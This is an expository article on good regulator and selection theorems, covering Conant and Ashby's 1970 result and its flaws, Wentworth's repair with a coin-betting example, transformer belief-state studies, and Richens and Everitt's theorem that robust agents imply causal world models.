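# Good Regulator theorems and when selection forces a system to build an internal world model

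## Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem and why it proves less than its title

The good regulator theorem is a 1970 result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. At the time, engineers regarded modeling a system as one of several ways to design a controller for it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that a model is necessary. They concluded that the designer of an airport traffic control system could start on a model without fear of wasting effort, and that the study of the brain would gain a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its environment.

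Conant and Ashby's paper is still taken seriously. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* introduces it for the Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers in complexity science. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite it as proof, or close to proof, that an agent needs an internal model to act optimally. The underlying question is whether doing well at a task forces a system to contain a model of its surroundings. If it does, one can infer something about the inside of a brain or a trained neural network from its performance alone.

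A regulator is the part of a set-up that chooses an action R to control an outcome Z. The rest of the set-up has a state S, which the regulator does not choose. In a heated room, S might be the weather, R the heater setting and Z the indoor temperature. A policy is the rule that gives the regulator's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each thing it may observe. If the regulator observes S directly, its policy can map states to actions. If it observes only some evidence X about the state, the best it can have is the posterior P(S|X), the probability distribution over states given that evidence. The entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how spread out its probability distribution is. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and 2 bits when there are four equally likely outcomes.

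A behavioural result is about which actions follow which inputs, and a structural result is about what a system stores or computes inside. The first does not imply the second. Two calculators may return the same product for every pair of numbers even though one multiplies and the other looks the answer up in a table. A world model, in the broad sense, is information in an agent from which one could predict the state or behaviour of its environment, so the claim that an agent has one seems to be structural. Much of the trouble with the 1970 theorem is that its title states a structural result while its proof establishes a behavioural one.

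A selection theorem shows that any system selected for good performance in some class of environments must have a certain structure or behaviour. In September 2021, John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposed a research programme to find such results for agents produced by natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition. The aim is to learn whether these agents have world models and goals, what kind of data structure could represent them, and how they relate to the agent's physical makeup. Wentworth counts the good regulator theorem as an existing but imperfect example.

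### The set-up and the proof

Conant and Ashby start from Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 account of regulation. Disturbances tend to push a system's outcome out of some set of good outcomes, and a good regulator keeps the outcome in that set whatever the disturbance. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture, and the good outcomes are those in which the shot hits the bird.

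For the proof, Conant and Ashby then replace this criterion with the requirement that the entropy H(Z) be as small as possible. They use entropy because it applies even when one can only classify outcomes and not measure them, as with the species of fish that a trawler catches.

The state S has a fixed probability distribution. The regulator's policy is a conditional distribution P(R|S), so the regulator can respond differently to each state and can also randomise. S and R together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if its policy minimises the entropy H(Z), and according to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, R = h(S).

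The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal policy, in some state s, gives positive probability to two actions that lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Moving a little probability from one action to the other raises the overall probability of one outcome and lowers that of the other by the same amount. Entropy falls whenever two probabilities become more unequal while their sum stays the same. Moving probability towards the outcome that is likelier overall, or towards either if they are equally likely, therefore gives a policy with lower outcome entropy than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

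An optimal policy may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions for each state leaves Z unchanged and gives a policy with a single action per state, which is a function from S to R. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator because it contains no needless randomness. To keep the proof short, they also assume that all optimal policies produce the same distribution over outcomes, but the argument works without this assumption.

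For example, suppose S takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and Z is S + R modulo 4 (the remainder when S + R is divided by 4). A regulator that always plays the same R leaves Z as spread out as S, with an entropy of 2 bits. A regulator that plays R = −S always gets Z = 0, so the entropy is 0. Now suppose this second regulator changes its policy only when S = 0, picking R to give Z = 0 half the time and Z = 1 the other half. Z then equals 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 7/8, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Shifting probability back towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy again, as in the proof.

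The word "model" makes some sense in this example, because anyone who knows R can work out S. But if the rule were Z = R for every S, a regulator that always chose R = 0 would give Z an entropy of zero, and any regulator that varied its action with the state would do worse. This optimal regulator is constant, and a constant is a function of S (it assigns the same action to every state). The regulator therefore satisfies the theorem's conclusion and counts as a "model" of the system, even though its action does not depend on the system's state.

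### What the theorem leaves out

The constant regulator also has physical examples. Thobani describes a golf green that slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter stuck at 63 degrees is then a good regulator, and its angle is trivially a function of where the hole is, but it does not represent the hole's location or anything else. At the opposite extreme, Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator which merely copies its input to its output would count as a model of a system of any complexity.

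According to the abstract of the 1970 paper, the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure. But the mapping h need not be one-to-one, and the proof gives no reason why it should preserve any structure. How much of S one can recover from R depends on the task. If Z in the example above recorded only whether S + R is odd or even, the regulator would need only one of the two bits in S. After a long discussion of rival definitions of isomorphism, Conant and Ashby remark that one might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions. They believed their case was natural enough to be worth stating anyway.

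The proof also assumes that the regulator fully observes the state S. The paper's opening discussion has disturbances reach the regulator by some route, possibly an indirect one, but the proof uses P(R|S), which conditions the regulator's response on the state itself. This removes most of the reason to have a model, because people build models to infer what they cannot see from what they can, and here the regulator has nothing left to infer. The 1970 proof does not apply when the evidence leaves S uncertain and the regulator has only a posterior to act on.

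The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but say these are all unnecessarily complex. Thobani notes that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, there is also one whose action is a function of S, and doubts that such a regulator is simpler to build. Many physical devices are naturally noisy, and removing the noise can take extra engineering.

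These complaints took a long time to appear in print. In 2016 the mathematician John Baez wrote on the blog Azimuth that he had got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion. He offered a guess at its essential core instead. Wentworth was blunter in 2021, saying the paper had "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a piece of mathematics. On his reading, the theorem shows that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves exactly like one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. This does not imply that the regulator actually reconstructs the state, and Wentworth looked for extra conditions under which it must store a model. The theorem is a correct but modest result about a regulator's behaviour and establishes nothing about its internal structure.

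### Low entropy and good outcomes

Another weakness is that the theorem defines a "good" regulator as one that keeps the entropy of the outcome low, even if the outcome is bad. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage will succeed on some days and fail on others, for reasons outside its control, so the state of the streets varies. A regulator that does nothing counts as better, because streets that are full of garbage every day have lower entropy.

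The 1970 definition is partly defensible. Conant and Ashby state it openly, and Thobani passes on a reviewer's suggestion that they may have seen keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part and the location of that range as a matter of choice. This is right in the modulo-4 example, because the policy R = 2 − S holds the outcome at 2 exactly as firmly as R = −S holds it at 0, and a designer can pick whichever target they want. The defence fails where some targets are easier to hold than others, as in the city.

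Wentworth answered that the choice between minimising entropy and maximising expected utility matters little, because utility (a number for how desirable an outcome is) can be recoded as entropy. One subtracts a constant so that every utility is negative, then attaches random coin flips to each outcome, two for a utility of −2, three for −3, and so on. Worse outcomes then have more noise, so a regulator that minimises the entropy of the noisy variable should maximise expected utility.

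Another commenter found that this needs a correction. The entropy of the noisy variable is the average number of flips plus the entropy of the original outcome, so minimising it doesn't always maximise expected utility. Suppose one policy yields a utility of −3 for certain, while another yields −2 or −3 with equal probability. The second is better on average, at −2.5, but its noisy variable has an entropy of 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 bits, against 3 bits for the first. A regulator that minimises entropy would therefore choose the worse policy. Reducing the noise attached to each outcome z by −log₂ p(z) bits cancels the extra term. The second policy's total then drops to 2.5 bits, below the first policy's 3.

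The corrected recoding works on paper, but the amount of noise on an outcome now depends on how probable the regulator makes that outcome, and for a sufficiently rare outcome the formula gives a negative amount. Wentworth also accepted that the 1970 proof does not cover the construction. The proof requires S and R to determine the outcome, and coin flips violate that requirement. Counting the flips as part of S would let the regulator see them before acting. The recoding therefore shows that entropy is a more flexible target than it looks, but it does not rescue the original theorem.

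### Regulators with no model in sight

Engineers and biologists raise the more practical objection that many real controllers seem to work without a model. A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it contains nothing one would ordinarily call a model of the house or the weather. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by a rule that is only slightly more complex. Wentworth explains in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that the cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when it falls the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the bacterium as keeping an internal model of the world, but their equations for it are those of a dynamical system with some feedback loops.

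Conant and Ashby call a thermostat's kind of regulation error-controlled, because the temperature has to go wrong before the device responds. They regard it as primitive, and it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. A cow has such a mechanism for its blood temperature, they write, but mostly as a reserve, since nerves in the skin normally detect a cold wind and trigger a response before the blood has cooled. They hold that the theorem covers both arrangements. But the theorem assumes a regulator that observes the full state and achieves minimal entropy, and an ordinary thermostat, which registers only the indoor temperature and lets it drift over several degrees, does not meet those conditions. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to the paper's title, if one takes "good regulator" in its everyday sense, but not to the theorem.

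The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976) is a related but stricter result from control theory. It applies to a controller that regulates perfectly and runs on its own once the error has vanished. Under some further assumptions, the states of such a controller must correspond one-to-one to the states of the source of the disturbances. Thobani argues that even this criterion is too permissive, because the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground can be described in a way that meets it.

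*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the apparent counterexamples and changes the meaning of "model" to accommodate them. The agent has an internal state that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading, and the environment has its own state. An observer chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the joint system never leaves once in it. This definition does not use entropy, and it does not require the agent to be optimal or to observe the environment fully.

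The observer can use the regulating set to assign beliefs to the agent. In each internal state, the agent is taken to believe possible all the environment states that occur together with that internal state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after an action and a sensor reading, the new beliefs include every environment state that the old beliefs and the reading leave open. The new beliefs may include other states, because this definition of consistency allows the agent to forget. They also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator if and only if it has such beliefs and is in a state where they imply success.

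In a toy example, a thermostat switches its heater off at a reading of 24 °C or more and on at 20 °C or less. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. If the heater is on and the room is between 19 and 24 °C, or the heater is off and the room is between 20 and 25 °C, the system stays within those bounds forever. The observer can therefore attribute to the "on" state the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 °C, and to the "off" state the belief that it is between 20 and 25 °C. If the thermostat reads 22 °C while the heater is on, the heater stays on and the attributed belief remains 19 to 24 °C, which is true but much vaguer than the reading. Another observer could start from a smaller regulating set, with 20 to 23 °C for "on" and 21 to 24 °C for "off", and attribute narrower beliefs to the same device.

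In the 1970 paper, the regulator is a model in the sense that its actions are an image of the system's states, whereas the regulator Virgo and colleagues describe has a model, in that its internal states stand for beliefs about the environment. They acknowledge that this model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, since the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. But they insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are really there in the dynamics. Their proof covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and they do not regard the extension to random systems as obvious.

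The larger problem is that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds the door open just by being there. It has only one internal state, so the theorem assigns it a single unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in one of the states in which doorstops work. Virgo and colleagues place a detective at the other extreme. The detective questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and the attributed beliefs would follow what the detective has learned about the case. Because attributed beliefs can be as trivial as the doorstop's, Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that designing a regulator should begin with building a model. Most systems of interest lie somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure where a given system falls.

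## Wentworth's 2021 repair and the conditions under which a model must be stored

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (February 2021) repairs Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator no longer observes the system's state and has to act on evidence about it. This result is more general than the original but still concerns only behaviour. In the second, the regulator has to store what it has learned before it knows what the information will be used for. This step does establish something about the regulator's internal structure.

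A betting problem illustrates both steps. The regulator receives X, a record of ten flips of a coin. The coin's bias (its long-run share of heads) is the system state S, and before the flips every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator may then buy a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip lands heads. If the record contains h heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/12, so when h = 7 the ticket is worth 8/12, or about 0.67.

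### Acting on evidence alone

The regulator sees X but not S, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. After an observation x, the expected utility of an action r is Σ P(s|x) U(r, s), summed over the states s, where U(r, s) is the average utility of taking action r in state s. The observation affects this sum only through the posterior P(S|x). If two observations have the same posterior, each action has the same expected utility after both, so an action that is best after one is also best after the other.

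If several actions tie for best, an optimal regulator could respond differently to the two observations. Wentworth regards this as unnecessary complexity, like the needless randomness in the 1970 proof. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the posterior. When X determines S, the action is a function of the state, as in the 1970 theorem.

In the betting problem, the records HHHHHHHTTT and THTHHHTHHH both contain seven heads and give the same posterior. If the ticket costs 0.52, an optimal regulator buys it after either record. It could calculate the posterior, count the heads and buy whenever there are at least six, or look up the record in a table with 1,024 rows. All three methods produce the same behaviour, so the result still constrains only what the regulator does.

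The argument works because expected utility is an average over observations, so the regulator can find the best action for each observation separately. The outcome's overall entropy is not an average of this kind. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and after either one the regulator can force the outcome to be 0 or 1. If it forces 0 after one and 1 after the other, the outcome is certain given the observation, but its overall entropy is 1 bit. Wentworth left open whether the result also holds for regulators that minimise entropy.

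Alfred Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that a regulator never needs to randomize its actions to minimize the entropy of outcomes. Suppose its policy is fixed for every observation except x, where it plays r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. The outcomes then have the distribution qA + (1 − q)B, where A is the distribution if the regulator always plays r₁ at x, and B is the distribution if it always plays r₂. Entropy is concave, so if A and B differ, their mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, and therefore more than at least one of them. The regulator would do better to always play the action that gives the lower entropy. If A and B are the same, mixing doesn't change the entropy, so a single action works equally well.

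The same reasoning applies when two observations give the same posterior. A regulator that plays r₁ after one and r₂ after the other produces the same outcomes as a regulator that cannot tell the observations apart and mixes the two actions. At least one of the two actions does as well or better when played after both observations. Harwood's proof also allows chance to affect the outcome once S and R are fixed, which the 1970 proof does not. Harwood notes that the theorem still describes only the regulator's behaviour.

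### Storing something for later

In Wentworth's second step, the regulator first sees X and keeps only M, some function of X. It then sees Y and chooses R from M and Y alone. The outcome Z depends on S, R and Y. Wentworth describes Y as determining which game the regulator will play. In the betting problem, Y is the price of the ticket, which the regulator learns only after the record of flips is gone. Y is independent of X and S, so the price gives no information about the coin.

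Wentworth proves that when the regulator plays every game optimally and stores as little information as it can, two observations lead to the same M if and only if they lead to the same posterior. Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that each combination of X and Y has only one best action.

If two observations x and x′ give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem after either one, so its best response to every possible Y is the same. Storing different values of M for x and x′ would use memory without changing any action. Since M contains as little information as possible, M(x) = M(x′).

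The proof also assumes that the set of games is rich enough, meaning that for any two observations x and x′ with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best actions differ. If M(x) and M(x′) were equal, the regulator would have the same information in both cases when that Y arrived, so it would act the same way. Its action would be wrong in at least one of the cases, and the regulator would not be optimal. Therefore, M(x) ≠ M(x′) for an optimal regulator.

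So M has exactly one value for each posterior. The values can be any labels, but anyone who knows the labelling can recover the posterior from M and nothing else about X. In this sense M is a model of S. A regulator that copies its input into M no longer qualifies if the copy contains more than the regulator needs, and one that stores nothing will lose some of the games.

The proof depends on four conditions:

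1. The regulator maximises expected utility exactly. If it may make small mistakes, it can give different posteriors the same M.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it acts. If X and Y arrive together, the regulator can go straight from input to action, and only the behavioural result remains.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains no more information than optimal play requires. If storage is free, M can be a complete copy of X.
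4. Later information can select among enough games that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one of them. If there is only one game, M need only contain the action to take.

### The betting problem in numbers

There are 1,024 possible records of ten flips. The order of the flips gives no information about the coin's bias, so there are only 11 posteriors, one for each number of heads h from 0 to 10. The ticket is worth about 0.58 after six heads and 0.67 after seven. At a price of 0.62, the regulator should refuse it after six heads and buy it after seven, so M must distinguish those two counts. If prices can fall in each of the ten gaps between neighbouring values of (h + 1)/12, M must distinguish all 11 counts. The counts are equally likely under the uniform prior, so M needs log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.46, while storing every flip in order takes 10.

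Now suppose the price is always 0.52. The regulator should buy after six or more heads and refuse after five or fewer, so M only has to indicate which to do. The probabilities are 5/11 and 6/11, so about 0.99 bits are enough. With this M, the regulator cannot tell six heads from ten, but it still plays optimally. The coin and the evidence are the same as before, but M no longer stores most of the model because no game requires it.

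### Testing the argument

Wentworth's theorem requires exact optimality. It puts no limit on how much of the posterior a nearly optimal regulator may discard, and in this example such a regulator can discard most of it. Suppose prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A regulator that stores the number of heads makes an average profit of about 0.160 per ticket offered, and one that stores nothing makes 0.125. One that stores only whether there were at least six heads makes about 0.151, or 95% of the maximum, with less than a third of the information.

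The proof uses minimality only to show that observations with the same posterior share a value of M. Without minimality, optimal play in a rich set of games still forces M to differ whenever the posterior does, so M still determines the posterior. But a recording of all ten flips also determines the posterior, and it is only data from which a model could be built.

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a blog post by paulom, shows that when M is too small to distinguish all the posteriors, no single way of compressing them is best for every utility function. If M can take only two values in the betting problem, a regulator that expects a price of 0.3 should separate three or more heads from fewer, while one that expects 0.7 should separate eight or more from fewer. The best information to store then depends on the regulator's goals as well as on the coin.

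The condition about a rich set of games comes closest to assuming the conclusion, since it requires every difference between posteriors to affect the choice of action in some game. It holds automatically if Y can select any bet on the state. Two different posteriors must assign different probabilities to some state or range of states. A ticket that pays $1 if the state is in that range, priced between the two probabilities, is worth buying under only one of the posteriors.

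Real tasks offer fewer bets. Suppose the record may contain either two flips or ten. After one head in two flips, or five in ten, the probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2. The original ticket is therefore worth the same after both records, and no price for it can distinguish them, although the longer record leaves much less doubt about the bias. A ticket that pays 1 if the next two flips are both heads would distinguish them, because it is worth 0.30 after the short record and 0.27 after the long one.

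A short critique, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues that a regulator needs to model only the utility that its actions will produce. This would explain why reinforcement learning can succeed without a model of the environment, by learning which choices lead to high reward. The critique treats regulator theorems as corollaries of an earlier result, the minimal map theorem, according to which the probability of an answer given some data is the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the question. In reply, Wentworth endorsed this view of the 1970 theorem, and "at least somewhat" of the repaired one. The objection seems right. Under the condition on games, the regulator has to model as much of the system as its possible games make relevant to utility, which may be everything or almost nothing.

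Even when all four conditions hold, it is doubtful that storing M amounts to using a model. As paulom observes, M does not contain the whole posterior by itself. In the betting problem, M is one of 11 labels, and the label for seven heads does not determine that the ticket is worth 0.67. If the regulator had already known about eighteen earlier flips, nine of them heads, M would still need one label per count, but the ticket would be worth 17/30, or about 0.57, after seven heads in the new record. The policy that turns M and the price into a decision would have to differ, so paulom locates the model in M and the policy together. That policy can be a table of 11 cut-off prices, which the regulator can use without calculating a probability.

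The theorem also assumes a separate memory. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth acknowledges that it assumes the agent is divided into parts and then justifies calling one of them the model. The result is structural, but it gives no reason to expect an arbitrary system to have such a part. Wentworth described the theorem as a side project within a larger attempt to learn when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

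### Neural networks

In the comments on Wentworth's post, readers applied the theorem to neural networks. One treated the training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new image to classify as part of what arrives later. Training has to store whatever the network will need in the weights before the new images are known. Another applied the argument within a network, suggesting that training would come to favour components that compress earlier information and store it for use with later inputs. This commenter admitted that training data may not make every difference between posteriors matter, but expected networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks to build and use models of whatever had affected their performance so far. Wentworth called these points basically correct, but warned that one would have to work out what corresponds to S, X, Y, M and Z in each architecture.

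This argument has several gaps. Training produces networks that perform well but not necessarily optimally, and the betting problem shows how much of a model a system can lack while still performing well. Ordinary training also puts no direct limit on the information in the weights, so a network can memorise details it does not need. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can access earlier parts of their input while processing later ones, so within a single text they may lack the bottleneck the proof requires.

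Researchers have nevertheless found posteriors inside trained transformers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks to predict the next symbol from sources with a few hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated the exact posterior over the hidden states and used linear regression to look for it in the network's activations. For a source with three hidden states, the posteriors form a fractal pattern, which the regression recovered from 64-dimensional activations. The pattern vanished when they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences. Another source has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between posteriors closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances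 between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols, much as M keeps distinctions that matter only for some values of Y. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the posteriors to update its predictions. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the posteriors linearly, so perfect performance does not require this format.

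Later experiments suggest that networks store these representations in few dimensions and use them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols. A joint posterior over all five varies in 242 dimensions, while separate posteriors need only 10 in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, whereas representing the joint posterior would have required 135. When added noise made separate posteriors inaccurate, networks still learned them first and used more dimensions only later in training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on the interaction of two agents represent a separate posterior for each and causally rely on these representations.

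But good prediction does not guarantee the model a human would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested a network that predicted planets' paths accurately. When they used it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions fitted a nonsensical force law instead of Newton's law of gravitation. Predicting orbits is a narrow set of games in Wentworth's sense, and the network could evidently play them well without representing the forces correctly.

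## Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem that adapting to changed environments requires a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the bet fixed and changes the environment, whereas Wentworth's theorem varies the bets on the same coin. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent does well after every change of a certain kind, an observer can work out a causal model of the environment from the agent's policy. A causal model is a graph showing which variables influence which, together with probabilities. It predicts the effects of interventions, which are outside changes to how a variable gets its value. "World model" here means this reconstructed model, and whether the agent contains anything like it is a separate question.

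### The set-up

The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, connected by a causal graph without loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and its probabilities depend only on its parents' values. The variables include every cause shared by two or more of them. The agent observes some or none of the variables and makes a single decision. Its utility depends on the decision and some of the variables. The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, but not the graph or the probabilities.

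A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It might fix the variable at one value, add 2 to it, or turn true into false. A more general intervention could make one variable depend on another and so create a loop in the causal graph. Ruling out such loops would require already knowing the graph, so Richens and Everitt use only local interventions and mixtures of them. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities.

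The agent receives a description of the intervention or mixture before it acts, but it cannot practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to adjust at once, without trying out random decisions.

The theorems make two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that helps determine the utility. Most control problems violate this assumption, but image classification satisfies it because choosing a label does not change the picture. The second is that at least two of the environment's possible probability distributions have no optimal policy in common. Otherwise the agent could follow one policy everywhere and would not need to know anything about its environment.

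### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. These include variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a symptom a doctor uses to diagnose a disease.

Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. An agent's regret is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. If regret is at most δ after every intervention, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the model's probabilities grow linearly with δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak influences, but it contains no false arrows.

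Theorem 3 is the converse. The causal model is enough to calculate an optimal policy for any utility function over its variables, even after non-local interventions. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, regret grows linearly with ε. Learning to adapt and learning a causal model are therefore equivalent, in the sense that each supplies the information needed for the other.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

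Suppose an agent guesses whether a machine is faulty, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The true fault rate p is 0.2, so the best guess is that the machine works. Now suppose someone breaks the machine with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The machine is then faulty with probability q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes to "faulty" when this passes 1/2, at q = 0.375. An observer who does not know p can find this threshold by telling the agent different values of q and seeing where its guess changes. The observer can then work out p by solving q + (1 − q)p = 1/2, which gives p = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2.

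Flips can also reveal the direction of influence between two variables. Suppose the machine's maintenance records show that overheating and bearing wear usually occur together. The records fit equally well whether wear causes heat or heat causes wear. The agent guesses whether the machine has exactly one of the two problems. This becomes a guess about heat if the observer specifies the state of the bearing, and a guess about wear if the observer specifies the temperature.

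In truth, 30% of bearings are worn, and a machine overheats with probability 0.9 if its bearing is worn and 0.2 if it is sound. The observer fixes one variable, adds a second intervention with probability q, and looks for the flip:

| Fixed by intervention | Added with probability q | Best guess flips at | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing sound | Machine made hot | q ≈ 0.375 | Hot: 0.2 |
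| Bearing worn | Machine made cool | q ≈ 0.444 | Hot: 0.9 |
| Machine hot | Bearing made worn | q ≈ 0.286 | Worn: 0.3 |
| Machine cool | Bearing made worn | q ≈ 0.286 | Worn: 0.3 |

Changing the bearing changes the probability of heat, but changing the temperature leaves the probability of wear at 0.3, so the causal arrow runs from wear to heat. The records alone would have shown only that wear and heat are correlated, with worn bearings in 66% of hot machines and 5% of cool ones.

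An agent with the arrow the wrong way round would expect a new bearing to leave the overall rate of overheating unchanged at 41%, so in the first row of the table its guess would flip at q ≈ 0.15. For q between about 0.15 and 0.375, it would guess wrongly, with a regret of up to 0.36. An agent trained only on the maintenance records cannot tell which of the two graphs is right without further assumptions about how causes work. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to such changes involves a hidden causal discovery problem, though their theorem does not imply that training will solve it.

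With more variables, the observer works backwards from the utility. The observer uses interventions to fix all the variables outside a chosen path to the utility, and the flips in the agent's decision give the probabilities for the variables that enter the utility directly. The observer then uses those to calculate the probabilities for their parents, and so on up the graph. Richens and Everitt find this surprising because the observer sees only how one decision responds, yet recovers relations among variables that neither the observer nor the agent may be able to see.

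The recovered model predicts the effects of interventions, but it does not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular machine that overheated would have stayed cool with a sound bearing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same point about models of how actions change an environment's state. Even exact probabilities for each action's effects do not settle such questions, because the answers depend on how chance would have played out under a different action.

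### Agents that make mistakes

In the fault-guessing example, if the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it can guess either way whenever the probability of a fault is between 0.45 and 0.55. Its guess may therefore flip anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375, and the observer's estimate of p could be as low as 0.11 or as high as 0.27. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.192 and 0.208. Cutting the regret to a tenth cuts the error to about a tenth, as Theorem 2 predicts. If the regret bound is loose enough, even a completely random policy satisfies it, and the observer learns nothing from that policy.

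Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a choice between two decisions and two hidden binary variables. They drew the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the causal arrow between the variables at random. The simulated agent chose randomly between the two decisions if the worse one was within the regret bound, and otherwise took the better one. To compare environments, they divided the bound by the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention.

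Errors in both the graph and the probabilities rose with the regret bound, but apparently less than proportionally. At a bound of 30%, the method still found the right arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with half for guessing. The proof guarantees small errors only when regret is small, so this result is encouraging for the method. But Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' decisions from the true environments and then added mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a causal model from an agent that adapts fairly well, but it doesn't test whether training produces such agents.

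### Testing the claim to a better good regulator theorem

Richens and Everitt describe their result as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem". The claim to precision is fair, because a constant regulator counts as a model under the 1970 theorem, whereas the 2024 theorem excludes tasks that a constant policy can solve and specifies exactly which graph and probabilities the observer can recover. However, the 2024 theorem requires a much stronger assumption about how well the agent performs.

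The agent has to do well under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable. Richens and Everitt say that such mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the environment. The mixtures work like the ticket prices in Wentworth's betting problem, because with a fine enough range of them, every difference in probability affects some choice. If the saboteur in the fault-guessing example always broke the machine or never did, the agent's two guesses would show only that p is below 1/2. If q moved in steps of 0.1, the agent's guesses would place p between about 0.17 and 0.29. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

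Richens and Everitt also count hiding some of the agent's observations as a local intervention. A blog post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, disputes this because fixing a variable at a constant value would hide it from the agent but would also affect everything the variable influences. The proof needs the agent to cope with missing observations as well as changes to the environment.

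The same post objects that real agents have to detect changes with their senses, while this agent receives a description of the change from outside the environment. One of the paper's two authors agreed in the comments that this is unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is "strictly harder". An agent that adapts without the description could also receive it and ignore it, so the theorem would still apply. This reasoning is sound, but it may cover very few agents. In the fault-guessing example, an agent that observes nothing and does not know q must make the same guess at every q, so it cannot keep its regret low for all values of q. An agent without a description can meet the theorem's conditions only if it can learn enough about the change from its observations.

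*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) examines how an agent could infer the change. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the environment and the intervention, and updates it after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a situation keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms require. But the agent starts with a causal model, so their result shows how to use such a model and does not extend the proof that adaptation requires one.

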